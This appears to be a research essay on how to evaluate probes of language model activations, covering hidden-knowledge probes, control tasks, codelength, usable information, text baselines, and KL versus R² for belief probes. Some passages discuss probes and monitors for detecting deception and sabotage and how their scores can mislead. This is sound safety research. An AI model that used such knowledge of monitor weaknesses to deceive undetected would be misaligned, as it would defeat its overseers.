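One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect answers form eight correct-incorrect pairs. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), P(True) ranked five (K = 0.625), and the probe ranked all eight. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. With half credit for this tie, as in AUROC, it would have scored 0.69.

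A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because adding the same number to every score leaves K unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues calculated P(True) from only two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", so it ranks answers exactly as the logit margin between those tokens does. P(True) was the best of the three output scores in every setting, and the probe still beat it. The models were about as large as the 8B model for which Villuri and colleagues found a gap of only 0.008, so size probably doesn't explain the different results. The task is a more likely reason, because the logic problems supply all the necessary information in the prompt, while factual questions require the model to retrieve it.

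The 40% figure still warrants caution, partly because a relative gap looks larger when the baseline is low. In any single comparison, K can be 57% higher only if the best output score has a K of 0.64 or less, not far above the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no training. Its correct training examples matched the dataset's wording exactly, and its incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce stranger text. The probe may have partly learned to recognise tidy wording.

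Comparing probes with a baseline that uses only the text could test whether a model knows more than it says. Villuri and colleagues tried such a baseline on models that wrote their own logical conclusions. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of at least 0.947 for the 4B model. Probes on the activations reached at most 0.837.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. But this knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers chose the sampled answer with the highest probe score, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. Adding the correct answer to samples that lacked it raised accuracy to 32.0%. A 40% advantage in K therefore improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage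 points, mainly because the probe could choose only from answers the model had generated.

More recent studies find unexpressed knowledge without probes. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The correct token gives away part of the answer, but the models also continued correct beginnings more confidently than incorrect ones of the same type and prior probability, so they seem to have recognised some answers they hadn't produced.

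*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks that supplied the original context, but as known only if the model succeeded on all four questions about it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each task and question, 99% of the facts would count as stored and 66% as known, even though all the tasks and questions were equally hard.

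The successes surely weren't independent, so the definitions probably explain less of the gap than this. Another result doesn't depend on the definitions. Models did worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia presented the fact, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. Reasoning step by step also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. An answer that a model gives after some reasoning isn't hidden in any strong sense, so researchers who claim to have found hidden knowledge should report how hard they tried to elicit it.

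### Grammar and the choice of comparison

Studies of grammar show that the choice of score can reverse the result on the same test sentences. Linguists often test models with minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, compared this probability test with difference-of-means probes on 25 models. The probes generally did worse when they had to classify each sentence separately at a fixed threshold, but the probability test only had to choose the better sentence of each pair. When the probes also chose between paired sentences, their results ranged from 13.4 percentage points below the probability test to 6.89 points above it, and larger models tended to do better. The fixed threshold had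 put the probes at a disadvantage, as it had the YES answers in the logic experiment.

AUROC can change the outcome in the probe's favour. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained logistic regression probes on ordinary English sentences and scrambled versions of them. On English minimal pairs as a whole, the probes beat sentence probability on both paired accuracy and AUROC. But the two scores disagreed on Dutch sentences and on English pronoun agreement, as in the example with the cats:

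| Test and model | Score | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement, OLMo-2-7B | Paired accuracy | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pronoun agreement, OLMo-2-7B | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Dutch, Llama-3.1-8B | Paired accuracy | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Sentence probability does well on pairs because the two sentences have nearly the same words and meaning, so grammar accounts for most of the difference in score. AUROC also compares sentences from different pairs, where rare words or an unusual topic can affect the score more than grammar does. If the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences score −2.0 and −2.5 in one pair, and −4.0 and −4.5 in another, paired accuracy is 100%. AUROC is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence in the second pair scores lower than the ungrammatical one in the first.

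Paired accuracy better tests whether a model prefers the correct form when everything else is equal. AUROC is more relevant to a lie detector, which has to score single statements from many topics and rarely has a matching false version for comparison.

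## Does the score measure the representation or the probe?

A probe learns its task from labelled examples, so part of its score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from that word's activations. If the activations only identify the word, a large enough probe can memorise from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb. It will score well on new sentences even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

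Researchers first studied this problem in grammar probes, but it matters again now that safety probes are becoming more flexible. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, uses a probe that combines activations across all layers and token positions, partly because models may represent deception in several ways or along many directions, which a single linear direction could miss. But a probe this flexible can also learn more by itself.

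### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave a probe a task with meaningless answers to measure how much the probe could learn by itself. They took English text with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as before. If "table" received the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

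Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and small neural networks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the large network also learned nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units lowered its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, so using a linear probe doesn't remove the problem.

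Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network, its accuracy was nearly as high as on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can memorise less from the second layer because a word's identity is harder to read there.

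*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference needs more caution, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A neural-network probe got 69.6% of the random tags right on the trained model but 45.7% on the copy.

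Li and colleagues also tried a method that trains a prefix for the prompt, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The control task makes this method look like the one that learns most by itself, because its selectivity was the lowest of the three, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. But its results on the randomised copy suggest that it learns the least. It got only 13.1% of the real tags right there, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes got 47.9% and 38.8%.

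These control tasks need words that recur. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, and most deception labels apply to a whole transcript that occurs only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves their link with position and breaks any other. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average gap in AUROC was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could test a deception probe the same way by shuffling labels among transcripts on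 the same topic.

### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of learning as part of the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a probe, Alice could use a code in which a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to it. A label with probability 1/2 would take one bit, and a nearly certain label would take almost none. The total would be the probe's log loss summed over all labels, in bits instead of nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

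Bob doesn't have the probe, however, and sending its weights would take bits as well. The online code gets around this:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

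If the first block has t₁ labels, then

online codelength = t₁ log₂ K + (log loss in bits on each later block, using the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Each block is new to the probe that encodes it, so memorised labels help only if they carry over to new cases. As an invented example, suppose Alice sends 800 yes-or-no labels using activations from one of two models, P and Q:

| Labels sent | Bits per label with P | Bits per label with Q |
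|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Last 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 250 | 390 |

By the last block, both probes have the same log loss, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. Q's codelength is 140 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that loss. Codelength therefore measures both how easily a probe can extract the property and how well it predicts in the end.

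Voita and Titov compared real and random tags using ten neural-network probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. These are the results for ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context:

| Measure | Real tags | Random tags | Probes favouring the real tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5–93.7% | 92.7–97.2% | 2 of 10 |
| Online codelength (thousands of bits) | 163–173 | 275–438 | 10 of 10 |

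Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong for the other eight probes, which seems a little harsh. A random tag depends only on the word, so the input layer is enough to get it right for every familiar word. A real tag can depend on context ("love" may be a noun or a verb), which the input layer lacks. Accuracy reflects that difference correctly. Codelength is longer for random tags because the probe must learn each word's tag separately, whereas real tags follow patterns that it can learn from a few words and apply to others. On ELMo's two higher layers, accuracy also favoured the real tags with all ten probes.

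Codelength also separated trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a different part-of-speech test, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate, and one on a version with random weights above the input layer was 95.7% accurate. Their codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, respectively.

A long code can also result from poor training settings. A flexible probe fitted to a few examples often makes confident errors, which log loss penalises heavily. Voita and Titov had about 950,000 labelled words, so the early blocks mattered little, but many safety datasets have only a few thousand transcripts. Reassuringly, a second type of code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

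### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited predictor. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regression probes. Each can state a probability for the label Y with or without the activations A. H_V(Y | A) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves with the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

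I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

Without activations, the best prediction for a yes-or-no property is the base rate. V-information is therefore how much the best probe in the family lowers log loss compared with always predicting the base rate. Probe C had a log loss of 0.025 nats, compared with 0.056 for the base rate. If no probe in the family could do better, the V-information would be 0.031 nats. V-information can't be negative, because the family has to include predictors that ignore the activations, but an estimate from test data can be negative if the fitted probe does worse than the base rate.

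The choice of probe family can change the answer completely. Suppose two activations are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can do better than the base rate, so the V-information for linear probes is zero, but a network with a hidden layer can predict the property perfectly, so for such networks it is one bit. A claim that activations contain information about deception is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of probe that can extract it.

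V-information assumes the best probe in the family has already been found, so unlike codelength it doesn't depend on how many examples it takes to find that probe. If the best possible log loss were 0.2 bits per label for both P and Q, their V-information would be the same.

### Can activations hold more than the text?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to limiting the complexity of probes at all. A better probe has a smaller KL divergence from the true probabilities, so its log loss gives a better estimate of the information present. They therefore argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They also saw no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

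Activations can't hold more information about a label than the text does, by the limit that Gao applies to monitors. If no two texts produce identical activations, the activations can't hold less either, because someone could in principle recover the text from them. The amount of information then doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and an untrained network would hold just as much if it kept all texts distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, in this sense, looking for syntax in a sentence's activations is pointless.

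Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that measuring this kind of information was never the goal. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the plain text, but only for a reader with unlimited computing power. Decryption makes the document more useful to any reader with limited computing power, and so raises its V-information. A model's layers can likewise transform text so that a linear probe can read a property it couldn't read from the words.

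Pimentel and colleagues' own results suggest that such limits matter. They compared multilingual BERT, a language model, with word embeddings that ignore context, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. But the estimates of this information were lower for BERT in six languages, by up to 4.2% in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the finite training data and called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

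Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later proposed measuring the information available to a learner that has seen N examples. As N grows, this quantity approaches V-information if the true probabilities lie outside the learner's family, and ordinary mutual information if they lie within it. These critics thus accepted that a useful measure has to limit the predictor, although nobody has settled which limits are right. A safety team could base the limits on what it uses in practice, such as a linear probe and as many labelled transcripts as it can afford.

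### Baselines for a probe's score

A probe's score should at least beat the base rate. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports a probe that labels names of people, places and other entities with 93.5% accuracy, but always giving the most common label would reach 86.1%.

Training a probe on random labels can reveal errors in the test procedure, but it can't rule out that the probe learned the task itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe with attention to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% after training on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads out information without doing extra computation. But random labels contain no pattern that applies to new questions, so even a very capable probe would score near chance. A linear probe with the same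 training settings reached only 31.9%, so the result depends heavily on using the more flexible probe.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a better control than random labels. The paper studies a model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The probe predicts the robot's intermediate positions, which the training data didn't show. The control keeps the same model but changes the meaning of the commands, so the probe has to predict different positions. Jin and Rinard say this control is valid only if the altered task is at least as easy as the real one. If the probe still does better on the real positions, some of its performance must come from the model. Random labels fail this condition because they are harder to predict than real ones.

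Comparing a probe's score on a model with its score on an untrained copy tests whether training made a difference. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes for sentiment beat random guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on copies with random weights. By contrast, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four types of probe for distinguishing true from false statements about animals had AUROCs of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 to 0.58 on a randomised version.

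The difference between the tasks probably explains these results. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) notes that similar inputs remain similar after passing through random weights. Sentiment often depends on single words such as "awful", which a probe can still detect after random mixing, while the truth of a statement depends on how its words combine. If a probe scores higher on the trained model than on an untrained one, training contributed something, but that could be information about which words usually go together rather than a representation of truth.

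Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the probe needed the activations. McKenzie and colleagues built such a classifier from word frequencies, and it did much worse than their probe for high-stakes conversations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe in one of its tests of moral judgements to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least ten percentage points, a margin set in advance. Word-frequency classifiers ignore word order, so beating them is much easier than beating the strong text baseline that Gao asks for.

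Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can still hide what the probe adds, because a probe may do worse than a text classifier overall but catch cases that the classifier misses. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline's input alone and another on that input plus the activations, and measure how much the second improves on the first. McKenzie and colleagues found that many combinations of a probe and a text-based classifier beat either one alone, which suggests that the two used partly different information.

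Different controls can also favour different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent in theory. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two methods were only 0.09 to 0.16. They consider this close agreement because accuracy and log loss correlated just as weakly.

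### Information the model doesn't use

None of these baselines tests whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in all of a model's training examples, so it couldn't help with the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe what it does. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word, using removal of the same number of random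 directions as a control.

| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| Most common label | 13.2% | 59.3% |
| BERT's accuracy before removal | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| After removing the property | 12.3% | 94.2% |
| After removing random directions | 56.5% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information from the activations hurt BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so BERT was using that information. The start of a phrase was also easy to read from the activations, but removing it did no harm. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may have used phrase starts slightly. Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation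 of only 0.085 with importance to BERT, but six properties are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship.

A null result like the one for phrase starts is limited because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only from BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Researchers using other interventions have found that models do use what a probe detects. Belinkov cites Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its subject-verb agreement.

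The equivalent test for a deception probe would be to remove its direction and see whether the model deceives less often than after removing random directions. This kind of evidence is needed to claim that the direction helps cause deception, but not to use the probe as an alarm, because an alarm can work with any signal that reliably accompanies deception.

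## When should a probe be scored against a probability distribution?

A probe must be scored against a probability distribution when the safety claim is about how strongly a model believes something, because a yes-or-no label is too coarse to test that claim. Suppose the evidence in a prompt supports a belief of 0.6 in one answer and 0.4 in another. One probe reads (0.55, 0.45) from the activations and a second reads (0.95, 0.05). Both favour the first answer, so they score the same on accuracy. But their KL divergences from the correct belief are 0.005 and 0.556 nats. The second is much larger because that probe gives a 5% chance to an answer that should get 40%.

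Scoring the probes against only the belief's more likely answer would reverse this result. The label would always be the first answer, so the first probe would get a log loss of 0.598 nats and the overconfident one just 0.051. Labels drawn at random in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 avoid this problem. Over many cases, the average log losses approach 0.678 and 1.229 nats, which are the two KL divergences plus the belief's entropy of 0.673. Log loss on real outcomes therefore ranks probes as KL does in the long run, but only KL gives a perfect probe a score of 0.

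### The two directions of KL

These figures are for KL(p‖q), where p is the correct belief and q is the probe's output. KL(p‖q) weights errors by the correct belief, so it heavily penalises a probe that almost rules out a real possibility. KL(q‖p) weights them by the probe's output, so it heavily penalises a probe that puts much of its probability on something the correct belief almost rules out.

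The two directions can rank probes differently. Suppose the correct belief over three states is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02):

| Probe output | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.238 | 0.582 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.321 | 0.681 |

KL(p‖q) is lower for the even output because it gives substantial probability to both likely states. KL(q‖p) is lower for the narrow output, which puts very little probability on the second state but also puts little on the third.

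KL(p‖q) is usually the right choice for grading a probe, because it equals the expected extra log loss from predicting q instead of p when outcomes follow p. Language model training uses the same direction, lowering KL(r‖s), where r is the distribution of human writing and s is the model's (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the opposite direction when fine-tuning a guard, a model that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. On harmless texts, the training loss includes KL(new guard‖original guard), which keeps the new guard's outputs close to the original's.

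### What R² can hide

Many belief probes are linear regressions, which minimise squared error, and researchers usually report their R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A probe can have an R² near 1 and still make large relative errors on probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose the correct belief in some state is 0.05 in half the cases and 0.95 in the other half, and a probe outputs 0.001 and 0.999. Its R² is 0.988. Its KL divergence is 0.148 nats, compared with 0.495 for always outputting 0.5, so it removes only 70% of that baseline's error. If the state is a dangerous one, KL is the more useful measure, because it penalizes the probe more heavily for reporting a 1-in-20 chance as 1 in 1,000.

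One reason to use R² anyway is that a linear regression can output negative probabilities, for which KL is undefined. Researchers can use KL if they fit a probe that ends in a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

### Experiments with a known correct belief

To score a probe against a belief, researchers need to know what the belief should be. They can calculate it exactly if the text comes from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A reader who knows the process but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state. The resulting distribution is called the belief state.

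A simple HMM repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should consider it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit that happened to be 1. The reader should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the reader knows that the fixed 0 comes next.

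Shai, Marzen and colleagues introduced this example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on similar processes. In one three-state process, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted, and a linear regression on the 64 activations in the final layer recovered the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief states were paired with which activations, the regression placed every point near the centre.

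Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. They closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented differences between beliefs that don't affect the next-token prediction. These R² values compare distances, so they don't measure how accurately a probe reads any single probability.

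In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six off-the-shelf language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 HMMs. The probes had R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values.

The researchers used R² to score the probes and KL divergence to score the models' next-token predictions. Layers where probes read the belief state more accurately generally also yielded decoded predictions with a lower KL divergence from the correct ones. The researchers also used KL to test whether the models used the belief. When they replaced the belief encoded in the last ten positions with a different one, the predictions moved closer to those implied by the new belief than to those implied by the old one.

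The high R² values still need to be compared with a baseline. Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the previous one. Probes on the resulting activations also had surprisingly high R² values for three of the four families of HMM. The increase in R² with text from the full process is therefore better evidence than R² alone, and for some HMMs there was no increase. The researchers had also selected HMMs that the models could predict well, so the results may not apply to other HMMs.

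### When R² and the top guess disagree

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text much closer to ordinary English. While Gemma-2-2B generated the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight sparse-autoencoder directions. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Anyone who knows this rule and Gemma's token probabilities can calculate the correct probability that each direction is active.

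Jerpelea then trained a small "student" model on the text alone and fitted a linear probe to predict the correct belief. One control model learned from text written while the active direction jumped to any of the other seven, and another learned from text Gemma wrote without interference.

| Source of the belief | R² | Accuracy of the top guess |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
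| Control trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Control trained on ordinary text | Low | Above chance (0.125) |
| Exact calculation | 1 | 0.762 |

For the control trained on ordinary text, the probe's top guesses were better than chance, probably because the eight directions also occur in normal language, but its low R² means it recovered little of the correct belief. Suppose the correct belief puts almost all its probability on one state, and a probe gives that state 0.2 and the other seven about 0.114 each. The probe's top guess is right, but its squared error is only 16% lower than a uniform guess's. A regression with weak evidence tends to give predictions like this, close to the average but slightly towards the right state.

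Top-guess accuracy also can't reach 100%, because the text doesn't always determine the right direction. Even the exact calculation picks it only 76.2% of the time. The student's 57.7% is about three quarters of that, so judging it against 100% would make the probe look worse than it is.

Neither score alone shows that the student learned the ring. The control with random jumps wasn't trained on the ring, yet it had an R² of 0.41, so most of the student's 0.49 could come from recognising the active direction in recent text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of which switches are possible. The two models were indistinguishable before each document's first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help, which supports this explanation. The study tested only one ring and one set of directions, so it isn't clear how general the result is.

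### A belief probe scored by KL

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used KL both to fit its probes and to score them. The models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. An exact calculation gives the correct belief about how much the user cares about price, stops, duration and departure time. One version of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal reasoner with this belief, and another learned from the user's true choices.

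Before the final choice, the probe's KL divergence from the correct belief was 0.25 for the model trained on the ideal reasoner and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. A uniform distribution had a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes therefore recovered much of the correct belief from both models, but far from all of it.

On a test set where three of the user's choices were random, the KL divergence for the first model rose to 0.58. The correct beliefs were less certain on this set, but the probe still gave confident outputs because it had been trained on consistent users. Raising each output probability to the power of about 0.2, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, reduced the divergence to 0.059. The same operation would change the overconfident (0.95, 0.05) from the first example to (0.64, 0.36) and reduce its KL divergence from (0.6, 0.4) from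 0.556 to 0.004.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the high divergence was probably a calibration problem in the probe rather than a failure of the model's representation. That is plausible, but flattening any probe's outputs will lower KL when the correct beliefs are nearly uniform. The 0.059 figure supports their explanation only if it is clearly lower than the score of a uniform distribution on the same noisy data.

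A low KL also doesn't show that a model acts on the belief. When the researchers inserted a different belief into the activations, the model trained on the ideal reasoner gave the appropriate recommendation 77% of the time, averaged over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. The probe could recover much of the correct belief from the other model too, but that model gave the appropriate recommendation 52% of the time.

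### Success rates as targets

In these experiments, researchers could calculate the belief of an ideal reasoner. Most questions have no such target, but researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count how often it is right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) sampled 50 answers per question and fitted linear probes to predict the share that were correct. The probes used activations from before the model began to answer.

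For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's R² on test questions was 0.55, while its correlation with the success rate was 0.80. Correlation makes the probe look better because it ignores errors in the probe's scale and offset. Miao and Ungar also grouped the success rates into bins, which can average out some of the noise.

The target contains sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of answers. If a model's true success rate on a question is 50%, the rate measured over 50 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. With only 10 answers, the typical error is about 16 points. Because of this error, even a probe that predicted the true rates perfectly would have an R² below 1.

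Scoring probes against success rates ranks them in the same order as scoring them against all the individual answers. As in Murphy's decomposition, the average Brier score over the answers is the squared error against the success rate s plus s(1 − s). The s(1 − s) term is the same for every probe, but it means the two kinds of score can't be compared directly. When the success rate is 0.6, an output of 0.6 has a squared error of 0 against the rate and an average Brier score of 0.24 against the answers. Miao and Ungar report Brier scores as low as 0.021 after adjusting the models' stated confidence, but they compared confidence with success rates, so these figures aren't comparable to ordinary Brier scores.

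The same split holds for log loss, with KL divergence in place of squared error. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses squared error for success rates and log loss for single successes. Log loss would work for both, and would be the better choice if the claim depends on distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 5% one.

Success rates may also vary in ways that the activations don't encode. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B to state their confidence, using either success rates or a probe's outputs as targets. The success rates predicted performance on the training questions more accurately. But on other datasets, the version trained on success rates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.227, compared with 0.113 for the version trained on probe outputs. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model could learn the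 probe's outputs from its own activations, but could only memorise the rest of the variation in success rates. If so, part of a probe's error against success rates comes from information missing from the activations, and a better probe wouldn't remove it.

### Probe output and the model's own credence

A success rate measures how often a model is right, which can be very different from how strongly it believes its answers (its credence). Xi and colleagues found multiple-choice questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe's average output for these answers was 0.67. That is far too high as a prediction of correctness, because all these answers were wrong. It might be a reasonable estimate of the model's confidence, but the experiment had no independent measure of credence to check it against.

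Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe, which predicted the confidence the model stated when asked. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the success-rate probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The choice of target therefore largely determined what the probe measured, and neither target is obviously the model's credence.

Calibration can't show that a probe's probability is the model's credence either. Two calibrated probes can give the same statement different probabilities, as probes A and C did with the invented transcripts, and at most one of those probabilities can be the model's credence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) make a similar point in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, where they describe their own probes' calibrated outputs as estimates of "epistemic support", not direct observations of a single credence hidden in the model.

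Their study tests such estimates in other ways. In 12 language models, the probes assigned each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. The statements were about city locations, medicines and word definitions. The researchers then probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". They measured the stability of a belief P as the share of statements x for which the probability of "Given x, P" stayed above a threshold, counting only statements x that the model didn't disbelieve. For example, a model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which could make the first belief fragile.

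If the outputs were the credences of a coherent reasoner, the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" would be consistent with each other. They were exactly consistent for at most 0.21% of pairs in any model and subject, but the typical adjustment needed to make them consistent was small, at 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject. This is a squared-error measure, so like R² it gives little weight to large relative errors near 0.

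Dies and colleagues also compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. When a simulated user challenged the models, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11. This is modest evidence that the outputs are related to something that affects behaviour. The stability scores varied a lot with how conditional probabilities were estimated, but the rankings from different methods were positively correlated, so the order is more reliable than the exact scores.

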